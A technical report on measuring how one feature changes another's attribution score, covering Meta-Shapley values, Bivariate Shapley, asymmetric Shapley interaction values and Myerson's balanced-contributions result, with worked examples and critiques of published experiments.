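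Halving the interaction fails for integrated gradients. In the running example, it would give feature 1 a score of 3 + 6 = 9, but the actual score is 7. Breaking a single score into its parts therefore requires two numbers per pair only if the attribution method divides interactions unequally. With 100 features, the full table then has 9,900 numbers instead of 4,950, and Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interactions adds to the user's cognitive burden.

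### Interaction and effect modification in epidemiology

Epidemiologists distinguish interaction, which is symmetric between two exposures, from effect modification, which is directed. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) defines interaction as a difference between the effect of setting both exposures and the sum of the effects of setting each one separately. Effect modification involves setting only one exposure, E, and is present when its effect differs between groups of people who already have different values of the other exposure, Q.

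E and Q have different roles in the second definition, so one can modify the other's effect without the reverse being true. In VanderWeele's example, a trial of a hypertension drug, a gene changes how well the drug works and also affects hair colour. The drug's effect therefore differs between people with different hair colours, so hair colour modifies it. But the drug doesn't modify the effect of hair colour, because hair colour has no effect on hypertension. There is also no interaction, since dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change how well the drug works.

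He also gives an example of interaction without effect modification. A diet drug lowers children's weight by 12 units if everyone exercises a lot and by 7 if everyone exercises little. But researchers who simply compare active and inactive children find that the drug lowers weight by 10 in both groups. The active children also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug by as much as exercise strengthens it.

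Even a clear order in time doesn't give an interaction a direction. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* discusses how childhood and adult nutrition affect the risk of type II diabetes. Childhood nutrition comes first, but one can still rearrange the condition for an interaction so that either exposure is the one whose effect changes.

This literature supports the claim that "does j change the effect of i?" and "do i and j interact?" can be different questions, but it doesn't provide a direction for feature attribution. Effect modification is asymmetric because researchers set one variable and only observe the other. When we mask features with a fixed baseline, we set both. VanderWeele says this kind of case could be called "effect modification by intervention", but by his definitions it is an interaction, and interactions are symmetric.

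The terms are easy to mix up. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of research in California, found 107 studies that evaluated race or ethnicity as an effect modifier. In 23 of them, the researchers described their approach only with terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

### Causal order among features

Asymmetric Shapley values sound like a directed interaction measure, but they give one score per feature. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, wanted to use knowledge of which features cause which. If one feature completely determines another, the two may carry the same information, and the ordinary Shapley value then gives them equal credit. Frye and colleagues argue that one might prefer to give all of it to the cause. They therefore allow unequal weights on the orders in which features arrive:

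$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\bigr].$$

Here π is an order, P_i is the set of features that come before i in that order, and the weights w add up to 1. The function v gives the average prediction over data that match the features known so far. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, one gives zero weight to every order in which an effect comes before its cause. The scores remain efficient for any choice of these weights.

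Suppose v takes the values 0, 1, 4 and 10 from the earlier example. The ordinary Shapley values are 3.5 and 6.5. If feature 1 causes feature 2, only the order that adds feature 1 first remains, and the scores become 1 and 9. If feature 2 causes feature 1, they become 6 and 4. In both causal cases, the feature added last gets the full 5-point interaction. The model is the same in all three cases, so the scores differ because of what the user believes about which feature causes the other.

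Frye and colleagues applied this to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. The asymmetric value is useful for studying discrimination, but it doesn't measure how much sex changes the score of education or the reverse.

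Kelen and colleagues found that asymmetric Shapley values can also give credit to the wrong feature. If the outcome is the product of two independent variables that both average zero, neither helps predict it without the other. The variable added last gets all the credit, although both contribute equally. Someone looking for a root cause would put the cause first, so its effect could get the credit. The method works better when features carry overlapping information, since the later feature gets only the credit left over from the earlier one. Kelen and colleagues therefore suggest using it with generalized additive models, which add up separate functions of each feature.

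Recent work still uses direction in this causal sense. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, studied relapse-free survival in 845 people with colorectal cancer. Genes can affect survival through disease stage, so they placed genes before stage to include this indirect effect in the genes' score. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, proved that asymmetric Shapley values can be fast to calculate in some settings where ordinary ones are intractable. In some of their results, the causal order comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on each other. They warn that the arrows in such a network need not represent causes.

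### Information flow and correlated data

Information can also flow more in one direction than the other inside a network. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Through a mechanism called attention, each token's internal representation draws on those of other tokens, and one token can draw more on another than the reverse. In models that process text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

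Directed influence doesn't have to follow this route. When such a model reads "not funny", its representation of "not" contains no information from "funny". But masking "funny" can change the final prediction and with it the score of "not", so "funny" can still strongly influence "not". Attention is also only one part of the calculation. Baniecki and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether attention explains transformers faithfully and how to account for the network's other components.

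Statistical dependence is also different, because it is a property of the data. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, a machine-learning method, defines an interaction as a departure from an additive model. Two features can be strongly correlated without any such departure.

For example, suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but in the data x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the prediction is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with only x1, 0 with only x2, and 1 with both. There is no interaction, and neither feature influences the other's score. If we instead average over data that match the known features, as Frye and colleagues do, the predictions become ½, 1, 1 and 1, in the same order. The interaction is now 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½, which comes entirely from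 the correlation between x1 and x2.

Similarly, the network in the census experiment relied more directly on marital status than on relationship, a feature with values such as "husband", but averaging over matching data gave the two features equal scores because they were so closely correlated. A fixed baseline keeps such correlations out of the scores, but it can require running the model on impossible inputs, such as a husband who has never married.

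## How one feature changes another's score, and why Shapley values make the change mutual

In the running example, x1 + x1·x2² at (3, 2) with a baseline of zeros, feature 1's Shapley value is 9 when both features are present and 3 when feature 2 is masked. The presence of feature 2 therefore raises feature 1's score by 6. This subtraction is enough when there are only two features, but with more, the change can depend on which of the remaining features are present.

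In the earlier model x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 1), feature 1's Shapley value is 5. Masking feature 2 lowers it to 0, and masking feature 3 lowers it to 3. These drops of 5 and 2 add up to 7, more than the score we want to explain. Feature 1 gets 2 points from the three-way interaction, and they count twice because masking either of the other features removes them. The same double counting happened when we removed features from a prediction, and the Shapley value avoided it by averaging over feature orders. Baniecki and colleagues apply the same averaging to the score.

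### The metagame

Choose a feature i whose score we want to explain. Let φi(S) be the score that the attribution method gives feature i on the masked input where only the features in S are present. We recompute it from scratch for every masked input, with the same model and baseline. Baniecki and colleagues define a game, which they call the metagame, whose players are all the features except i. The payoff of a set S of players is

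$$\nu_i(S) = \phi_i(S \cup \{i\}).$$

Feature i is always present, so it isn't a player. The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of player j in this game:

$$\phi_{j\to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

The formula describes a process that starts with only feature i present and restores the other features one at a time in random order. The bracket is the change in i's score when j is restored, and the fraction is the probability that the features restored before j are exactly those in S. The meta-attribution is the average of this change over all orders.

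The individual term is i's score when every other feature is masked:

$$\phi_{i\to i} = \phi_i(\{i\}).$$

Any attribution method that we can run on masked inputs can supply the scores inside the bracket. The Shapley formula outside the bracket stays the same whichever method we choose. When the scores are also Shapley values, Baniecki and colleagues call the result the Meta-Shapley value.

For feature 1 in the three-feature model, the metagame has four payoffs, which are its Shapley values on four masked inputs:

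- features 2 and 3 both masked: 0
- only feature 2 restored: 3
- only feature 3 restored: 0
- both restored: 5

If feature 2 returns first, it raises the score from 0 to 3, and feature 3 then raises it to 5. If feature 3 returns first, the score stays at 0 until feature 2 raises it to 5. Feature 2's average contribution is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and feature 3's is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Repeating this for the other two features gives the full table.

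| Score being explained | Individual term | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | – | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 4 | – | 1 | 5 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |

In the running example, the serial Shapley value split feature 1's score of 9 into 6 for feature 1 itself and 3 for feature 2. The metagame never masks feature 1, so none of feature 2's effect is counted in feature 1's individual term, and the split is 3 for feature 1 and 6 for feature 2.

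### Hierarchical efficiency

Meta-attributions are always hierarchically efficient, as each row of the table illustrates:

$$\phi_i = \phi_{i\to i} + \sum_{j\neq i}\phi_{j\to i}.$$

Shapley values always add up to the payoff with all the players minus the payoff with none. In the metagame, the payoff with all the players is i's original score, and the payoff with none is the individual term. The meta-attributions therefore add up to the original score minus the individual term, so adding the individual term back gives the original score.

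This argument holds however the method calculates its scores, even for gradient × input, whose scores need not add up to the change in the prediction. If the method is also efficient, the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(b), as the 12 points do above.

For an efficient method that gives zero to features at their baseline, the individual term is the amount the feature adds to the baseline prediction by itself. Other methods can give a different value. For example, in the model x1², gradient × input gives the single feature a score of 3 × 6 = 18 at x1 = 3, although the prediction only rises from 0 to 9.

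Hierarchical efficiency is also a weak requirement, since quite different tables can satisfy it. Consider the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The prediction is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so each Shapley value is 1/3. Feature 1's score is zero unless both of the others are present. In the metagame for feature 1, whichever of features 2 and 3 is added back last raises the score from 0 to 1/3. Each is last in half of the orders, so each meta-attribution is 1/6. By symmetry, all six meta-attributions are 1/6.

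Two other measures also split feature 1's score of 1/3 into parts that add up to it: the serial Shapley value and the faithful Shapley interaction index, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar published in 2023. Each feature again gets half of every pair score, and putting this product into Baniecki and colleagues' formula gives the middle row below.

| Method | Individual term | From feature 2 | From feature 3 | Total |
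|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Half of the faithful index | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meta-Shapley value | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Feature 1 has no effect by itself in this model, so the zero in the last row is the easiest individual term to defend. The zero comes from defining that term as the feature's score with everything else masked. Hierarchical efficiency alone would allow any of the three rows.

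In this example, the meta-attribution from feature 2 to feature 1 is 1/6, which is feature 2's share of the credit for feature 1's score after splitting it with feature 3. Masking feature 2 has a larger effect, lowering feature 1's score from 1/3 to zero. To find the effect of removing feature 2, one therefore has to mask it rather than rely on the meta-attribution.

### What it costs

An exact calculation for one target feature requires its score on every masked input that contains it, and there are 2^(d−1) of those. Most gradient-based methods score all the features in one run, so the same runs can be used for every target. With Shapley values, the scores on a masked input depend only on predictions for inputs with at least those features masked, so the 2^d predictions needed for exact Shapley values are also enough to compute all the meta-attributions.

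Baniecki and colleagues calculate the values exactly for fewer than 20 features and recommend sampling above that. They suggest random sampling when there are a moderate number of features and many targets, because each masked input can contribute to many estimates. For many features and only a few targets, they prefer fitting a regression to the sampled scores, which uses the samples more efficiently but requires a separate fit for each target.

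For prompts to a language model, they used 32(d − 1) masked inputs. With d = 41 tokens, that is 1,280, whereas an exact calculation for one target would need 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Each masked input also requires a run of the attribution method, which usually takes more computation than a plain prediction.

### Two features

With two features, each Shapley value includes half of the pure interaction I. Masking either feature removes the interaction, so the other feature's score falls by I/2. In the running example, masking feature 2 lowers feature 1's score from 9 to 3, and masking feature 1 lowers feature 2's score from 6 to 0, so each feature's influence on the other is 6.

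The 6 points make up two thirds of feature 1's score and all of feature 2's. As with the ratios of effects discussed earlier, these fractions differ only because the features' individual effects differ.

### Balanced contributions

With more features, it is less obvious that the meta-attributions from j to i and from i to j are equal, because they come from two games with different payoffs. Game theorists found the reason they are equal decades before anyone explained neural networks with Shapley values.

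In *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), Roger Myerson studied how the outcome of a cooperative game might depend on which groups of players meet to make plans. He called these meetings conferences, and called a rule for dividing the gains fair if holding a conference always benefits all its members equally. He also considered a stronger threat, in which a player withdraws from every conference at once. He defined player j's contribution to player i as the amount i would lose if j withdrew in this way. A rule has balanced contributions if j's contribution to i always equals i's contribution to j.

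Myerson proved that every game has exactly one fair rule and that it is the only rule with balanced contributions. When players can transfer gains freely and everyone can meet with everyone else, this rule gives the Shapley value.

One player's contribution to another's share can be negative. In one of Myerson's examples, players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each if player 3 stays out, but the fair division among all three is 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12. Player 3's presence therefore lowers player 2's share by 1/12. If player 2 stays out instead, player 3 gets 1/4, so player 2's presence also lowers player 3's share by 1/12.

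Features don't bargain or make threats, so Myerson's reasons for wanting this property don't carry over to a model. The algebra does. His proof works by subtracting one Shapley formula from another. Write feature i's Shapley value as a sum over all the sets S that contain i:

$$\phi_i(N) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S) - f(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

This is the formula from the beginning of the report, except that S now includes i. If we mask feature j, each prediction f(S) becomes f(S∖{j}) and the weights stay the same. Subtracting the formula with j masked from the formula with j present gives

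$$\phi_i(N) - \phi_i(N\setminus\{j\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S) - f(S\setminus\{i\}) - f(S\setminus\{j\}) + f(S\setminus\{i,j\})\bigr].$$

If S doesn't contain j, masking j changes nothing, so the four terms in the bracket cancel. Only the sets that contain both i and j remain. For those sets, the bracket is a second difference, which has the same value if we swap i and j. The weight depends only on the size of S. Swapping i and j therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so masking j lowers i's score by exactly as much as masking i lowers j's.

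This covers the case where all the other features are present. But we can apply the same argument to any masked input that contains i and j, by treating the features that are present as the whole set. So for every set S of other features,

$$\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S\cup\{i\}) = \phi_j(S\cup\{i,j\}) - \phi_j(S\cup\{j\}).$$

The left side is the bracketed term in the formula for the meta-attribution from j to i, and the right side is the bracketed term in the formula for i to j. Both formulas sum these terms over the same sets S with the same weights, so the two meta-attributions are equal.

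The proof assumes only that f gives one number for each set of features. It still holds if we replace the fixed baseline with an average over a dataset, as long as the scores and the masking in the metagame use the same predictions f(S).

This equality provides a check on sampling, because any difference between the two directions in estimated Meta-Shapley values is estimation error. Someone who finds a small difference with another attribution method could compare it with the difference that Shapley scores give under a similar sampling budget.

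### One function behind the scores

Myerson's proof verifies the equality term by term. *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1989) describes the Shapley value in a new way, from which the equality follows almost immediately.

As Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, explains, a natural approach is to pay each player what the group would lose without them, but those payments generally don't add up to the right total. The losses of 15 and 12 in the running example are one such case. Mas-Colell and Hart therefore looked for another function, P, whose losses do add up. It gives every set of features one number, starting from P(∅) = 0, and it must satisfy

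$$\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[P(S) - P(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr] = f(S) - f(\emptyset)$$

for every set S. They proved that exactly one such function exists, which they called the potential, and that the losses P(S) − P(S∖{i}) are the Shapley values.

We can calculate the potential from the smallest sets upwards by rearranging the condition:

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\Bigl[f(S) - f(\emptyset) + \sum_{i\in S}P(S\setminus\{i\})\Bigr].$$

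In the running example, the potential P is 3 for feature 1 alone, 0 for feature 2 alone, and (15 + 0 + 3)/2 = 9 for both together. Removing feature 1 lowers the potential from 9 to 0, and removing feature 2 lowers it from 9 to 3, so their Shapley values are 9 and 6.

Now consider how much i's score changes when we mask j. The score is P(N) − P(N∖{i}) before masking and P(N∖{j}) − P(N∖{i, j}) afterwards, so the change is

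$$P(N) - P(N\setminus\{i\}) - P(N\setminus\{j\}) + P(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

This is a second difference of P, so it is the same whether i or j is removed first. In the running example it is 9 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 6. Similarly, Integrated Hessians is symmetric because the order of two derivatives of f doesn't matter.

We can also use the potential to test other methods. Starting from the baseline, we restore the features one at a time and add up the score each feature has when it is restored. If the scores come from a potential P, each one is the increase in P at that step, so the total must be the same in every order.

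In the running example, the totals for Shapley values are 3 + 6 = 9 if feature 1 returns first and 0 + 9 = 9 if feature 2 does. For integrated gradients, they are 3 + 8 = 11 and 0 + 7 = 7, and no single function can account for both of these totals. Feature 1 raises feature 2's score by 8 and feature 2 raises feature 1's by 4, so the two influences differ by 4, as the two totals do.

### Sharing larger interactions

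The Möbius terms show how much each group of features contributes to a meta-attribution. Let mS be the pure interaction of the group S. The Shapley value divides it equally among the members, so feature i gets mS/|S|. But i only gets this share when all the other members are present. In the metagame, the share is therefore a joint payoff of the other |S| − 1 members, and the Shapley value divides it equally among them. Adding up over all the groups that contain both features gives Baniecki and colleagues' formula:

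$$\phi_{j\to i} = \sum_{S \ni i,j}\frac{m_S}{|S|\,(|S|-1)}.$$

Swapping i and j changes nothing on the right side, so this is another proof that the directions are equal.

For the product of three features at (1, 1, 1), the only nonzero term is the three-way term, which equals 1, so the formula gives 1/(3·2) = 1/6, as before. In the model x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 1), features 1 and 2 have a pair term of 6 and share a three-way term of 6, so the meta-attribution between them is 6/2 + 6/6 = 4. Features 1 and 3 share only the three-way term, so their meta-attribution is 6/6 = 1.

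These numbers are half the pair scores that the Shapley-Taylor index gave earlier, which were 8 for features 1 and 2 and 2 for features 1 and 3. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this is always true. The Shapley-Taylor index divides each Möbius term equally among all the pairs in its group. A group of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each pair gets 2/(n(n − 1)) of the term, twice the share that the meta-attribution gets in one direction. The index for a pair is therefore the sum of the two directions. For a single feature, the index is the individual term.

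Baniecki and colleagues describe the Meta-Shapley value as a directional variant of the Shapley-Taylor index, which is how they construct it, but the two measures contain the same information. Halving the Shapley-Taylor score for a pair of features gives the meta-attribution in each direction, and the two directions are equal for every model.

### Efficient methods with equal influences

Other methods can also have balanced contributions, but the Shapley value is the only efficient method that does. If, on every masked input, a method's scores for the features present add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, and any two of those features influence each other's scores equally, then all the method's scores are Shapley values.

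Myerson's uniqueness argument, in this setting, works upwards from the smallest sets. When only one feature is present, efficiency determines its score. For a larger set S, balanced contributions determine the difference between any two scores,

$$\phi_i(S) - \phi_j(S) = \phi_i(S\setminus\{j\}) - \phi_j(S\setminus\{i\}),$$

because the right side only involves smaller sets, where we already know the scores. Efficiency determines the sum. Once we know the sum and all the differences, only one list of scores is possible, and the Shapley values meet both conditions. In the running example, the features score 3 and 0 alone, so with both present their scores must differ by 3 and add up to 15. The only solution is 9 and 6.

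An efficient method that departs from the Shapley value must therefore have unequal influences on some masked input, counting the full input as one with nothing masked. To find such an input, take a smallest set of unmasked features on which the method departs from the Shapley value. Both methods give the same total, so at least one feature gets more than its Shapley value and another gets less. The methods agree on every smaller set, so between these two features, the one that gets more also receives the larger influence. The meta-attributions for that masked input are unequal too, because the excess appears only in the last step of restoring the features and nothing cancels it.

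Asymmetric Shapley values, which give unequal weights to the orders in which features are added, are a simple case of unequal influence. If feature 1 must always come first in the running example, the scores are 3 and 12. Feature 1 then raises feature 2's score by 12, but feature 2 doesn't change feature 1's score.

This result requires efficiency. If we score each feature by how much the prediction drops when we remove it, contributions are balanced because f itself acts as the potential, but the scores in the running example, 15 and 12, aren't Shapley values. A method that isn't efficient can therefore give features equal influence on each other's scores without producing Shapley values.

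The words "some masked input" matter as well, because equal meta-attributions on the full input don't prove that a method agrees with the Shapley value. Consider

$$3x_1x_2^2 + 3x_1x_3^2 + 8x_1^2x_2x_3$$

at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents, so the scores are 6, 4 and 4. The Shapley values are 5⅔, 4⅙ and 4⅙. But the meta-attributions of integrated gradients are 3 in both directions between features 1 and 2, 3 in both directions between features 1 and 3, and 1 in both directions between features 2 and 3.

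The equality is a coincidence of the numbers 3 and 8. With feature 3 masked, only the term 3x1·x2² remains, and feature 1 changes feature 2's score by 2 while feature 2 changes feature 1's by 1. When feature 3 is present, the term with x1² adds an imbalance in the opposite direction, so the imbalances in the two cases cancel when averaged. A check for balanced contributions therefore has to compare the individual changes on each masked input before averaging them.

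## Directed measures built on Shapley values

Any two features change each other's Shapley values by the same amount, so a measure built on Shapley values can differ by direction only if it measures something other than this change. Bivariate Shapley and the asymmetric Shapley interaction value are both presented as ways to find asymmetric interactions within the Shapley framework. Bivariate Shapley gives a pair two different numbers, but the difference comes entirely from effects that the two features don't share. The asymmetric Shapley interaction value measures the change itself, so its exact value is the same in both directions.

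### Bivariate Shapley

To score features in the presence of feature j, Masoomi and colleagues define a gated game, in which any set without j is worth nothing:

$$f_j(S) = \begin{cases} f(S) & \text{if } j \in S,\\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S.\end{cases}$$

They then calculate every feature's Shapley value in this game. For a feature i other than j, only the sets that already contain j contribute, which leaves

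$$B_{j\to i} = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\ j \in S}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with some of the terms missing. It averages what i adds over all orders, but uses zero for the orders where i comes before j. In the running example, feature 1 adds 15 when it follows feature 2, which happens in half the orders, so the value for 2 → 1 is 7.5. Feature 2 adds 12 when it follows feature 1, so the value for 1 → 2 is 6.

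These numbers are portions of a score, not changes in one. They are closely related to the asymmetric Shapley values used for causal order. If j must come before i and all orders that respect this are equally likely, the asymmetric Shapley value of i is exactly twice the Bivariate Shapley value for j → i. In this example, doubling the two Bivariate Shapley values gives 15 and 12.

Arrow direction differs between papers. Masoomi and colleagues draw arrows from the feature that must be present to the feature being scored, and this section does the same. Baniecki and colleagues reverse the arrows when they compare Bivariate Shapley with other measures, so j → i means j's score when i is present. Their table therefore lists I/2, or 6, for 2 → 1 and (x1 + I)/2, or 7.5, for 1 → 2.

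### Where the difference comes from

To compare the two directions, write S as T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature. The weight becomes

$$w_T = \frac{(|T|+1)!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{d!},$$

and the two values are

$$B_{j\to i} = \sum_T w_T\bigl[f(T\cup\{i,j\}) - f(T\cup\{j\})\bigr], \qquad B_{i\to j} = \sum_T w_T\bigl[f(T\cup\{i,j\}) - f(T\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

Both contain the prediction with i and j present, so it cancels when we subtract:

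$$B_{j\to i} - B_{i\to j} = \sum_T w_T\bigl[f(T\cup\{i\}) - f(T\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

Predictions that use both features cancel out, so the difference compares i's strength without j to j's strength without i. With two features, it is half the difference between their Shapley values. In the running example, it is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, which is half the difference between the Shapley values of 9 and 6. With more features, the difference between two Shapley values is a sum of the same bracketed terms, but Bivariate Shapley multiplies each weight by (|T| + 1)/d, giving large sets more emphasis. The two differences can therefore occasionally have opposite signs.

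The model 8x1 + x2 has no interactions, so neither feature influences the other's score. Yet at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the value for 2 → 1 is 4 and the value for 1 → 2 is 0.5. Baniecki and colleagues make the same point about the running example, where half of feature 1's individual effect would stay in the pair's entries even if the interaction I were zero.

Möbius terms show exactly what each value contains. Feature i adds the pure interaction m_S of a group S when it is the last member of S to arrive. If j belongs to S, it has already arrived by then, so i's whole share of m_S/|S| counts. If j doesn't belong to S, then i must arrive after j as well as after the rest of S, which has probability 1/(|S| + 1). Therefore

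$$B_{j\to i} = \sum_{S\ni i,j}\frac{m_S}{|S|} + \sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\ S\not\ni j}}\frac{m_S}{|S|+1}.$$

The first sum is the same in both directions, so all of the asymmetry comes from the second, which contains only effects that do not involve j. In the running example, the value for 2 → 1 is 6 + 1.5, and the value for 1 → 2 is 6 + 0.

### Sinks and redundant features

Bivariate Shapley is more useful for finding redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues call i directionally redundant with respect to j if the value for j → i is zero, and they call two features mutually redundant if both values are zero. The earlier model outputs 0 with neither feature, 3 with feature 1 alone, and 10 with feature 2 alone or with both. The value for 2 → 1 is 0, half of feature 1's remaining effect of 0, and the value for 1 → 2 is 3.5, half of feature 2's remaining effect of 7. The values therefore correctly mark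 only feature 1 as redundant.

Masoomi and colleagues draw the values as a directed graph, with an arrow for each nonzero value. Their main example is the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a recurrent neural network classified as negative. Ordinary Shapley values put "awful", "worst" and "surprisingly" among the most influential words, with "surprisingly" pushing towards a positive label. But the graph has no arrow from "worst" to "surprisingly", which means "surprisingly" adds nothing once "worst" is present. There is an arrow from "surprisingly" to "worst", because "worst" still matters when "surprisingly" is present. "Awful" and "worst" have no arrow between them, so either can replace the other.

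In this graph, "awful" and "worst" are sinks: arrows lead into them but not out. Every other word loses its influence when either is present. "The" and "movie" are sources, with arrows leading out but not in, and their Shapley values are zero.

A classifier's confidence alone may explain a pattern like this. If "worst" by itself brings the probability of a negative review close to 1, other words can barely raise it further, whatever they mean. The missing arrows would still accurately represent what the words add, but they wouldn't show that the network treats "awful" and "worst" as synonyms.

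A value of zero can also result from effects that cancel. In a model with features i, j and k, suppose i raises the prediction by 2 when only j is present and lowers it by 1 when both j and k are present. The weights for these cases are 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, so the value for j → i is 2/6 − 1/3 = 0, even though i changes the prediction in both cases.

Masoomi and colleagues prove that if i is redundant given j, and k is redundant given i, then k is redundant given j. This matters for grouping interchangeable features. If we start from a set that contains j, add i, add k and then remove i, no step changes the prediction, so adding k directly can't change it either. The argument requires i and k to have no effect in each case, not just on average, and the proof ensures this by assuming that adding a feature never lowers the payoff. They acknowledge that the values in their own experiments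 can be negative, so the assumption doesn't hold there.

### Tests of Bivariate Shapley

Masoomi and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR10 photographs, IMDB film reviews, gene expression from the COPDGene lung study, and tables about census income, divorce and drug use. They explained up to 500 test inputs from each. They set masked features to zero in most cases, but used the average for the census data and the neutral answer of 3 for the divorce questionnaire.

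One experiment masked the features that the graph marked as redundant and, separately, the features that made others redundant. The table gives the average share of features masked and the accuracy afterwards. Accuracy here must mean agreement with the model's original predictions, because it reaches 100% on IMDB, where the model is right only 88.1% of the time.

| Dataset | Redundant features masked | Accuracy | Other features masked | Accuracy |
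|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPDGene | 1.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 6.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| MNIST | 77.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| IMDB | 3.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| Census | 23.8% | 100% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| Divorce | 22.2% | 100% | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| Drug use | 43.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 48.5% |

This comparison is very unequal for most of the datasets. Masking 96.5% of a review should do more damage than masking 3.5% of it. The MNIST result is much stronger, since masking over three quarters of the image changed no predictions while masking the rest changed most of them. The drug-use result is also fairly convincing because the two shares are similar. For the other datasets, masking the same number of features at random would have been a better control.

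Masoomi and colleagues also used the graph to rank features with PageRank, an algorithm that scores each node by how often a random walk along the arrows visits it. They inserted or deleted the top features first and measured how quickly the model's output changed. When they estimated Shapley values by sampling, the graph ranking and the ordinary Shapley ranking scored the same to two decimal places on both tests and all seven datasets. When they masked the lowest-ranked half of the features, accuracy under the two rankings differed only on CIFAR10, where it was 93.0% and 92.4%.

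Bivariate Shapley did much better than the symmetric Shapley interaction index, which reached 32.8% on CIFAR10 in the same masking test. But this result doesn't show that measuring direction helped, because Bivariate Shapley also includes individual effects, which the interaction index leaves out and which should improve a ranking of important features.

The sampling version of the method took 207 seconds per film review, but a version based on regression took 1.9 seconds because it reuses the same masked predictions for every gate. The regression version was somewhat less accurate at finding redundant features. On CIFAR10, masking the features it marked as redundant left 82.6% of predictions unchanged, compared with 94.6% for the sampling version, though the regression version also masked more features.

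### The asymmetric Shapley interaction value

Lu and colleagues criticise Bivariate Shapley for introducing noise into its interactions. Their own measure subtracts what i adds without j from what it adds with j:

$$A_{j\to i} = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\ j\in S}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Bigl\{\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr] - \bigl[f(S\setminus\{j\}\cup\{i\}) - f(S\setminus\{j\})\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

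In this formula, f(S) is the average probability of the predicted class when the words in S stay in place and other words or padding fill the gaps. The subtraction removes individual effects, so the additive model 8x1 + x2 now gets zero in both directions. But it removes the asymmetry too. Writing S as T ∪ {j} again gives

$$A_{j\to i} = \sum_T w_T\bigl[f(T\cup\{i,j\}) - f(T\cup\{j\}) - f(T\cup\{i\}) + f(T)\bigr].$$

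This is the formula from the proof of balanced contributions, which gives the amount by which i's Shapley value falls when we mask only j. The exact values are therefore equal in both directions for every model and every way of filling in masked features that gives each set of present features one prediction. This also holds for the version for groups of words, because it treats each group as a single player.

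In Möbius terms, the measure is the first of the two sums in Bivariate Shapley.

| Model | Bivariate Shapley, 2 → 1 | Bivariate Shapley, 1 → 2 | Asymmetric Shapley interaction value, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8x1 + x2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outputs 0, 3, 10 and 10 | 0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The measure is useful for predicting how one feature's Shapley value would change if we removed another. In the earlier model x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, it gives 5 for features 1 and 2, and 2 for features 1 and 3. These are the drops we found by masking, whereas the meta-attributions were 4 and 1.

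### Unequal numbers from an equal formula

Yet the values that Lu and colleagues published do differ between directions. These are some of their estimates for "you might not buy the ideas", which the language model BERT classified as negative:

| Pair | One direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "buy" | not → buy: 0.0814 | buy → not: 0.0392 |
| "might" and "not" | might → not: 0.0444 | not → might: 0.0149 |
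| "the" and "buy" | the → buy: 0.0028 | buy → the: −0.0558 |
| "the" and "not" | the → not: 0.1045 | not → the: 0.1026 |

Lu and colleagues' formula can't produce a difference between directions for any model, so grammar can't explain the first difference, which they attribute to "not" modifying "buy". The two directions differ by an average of 0.028 across the sentence's 15 pairs, and they have opposite signs in three of them.

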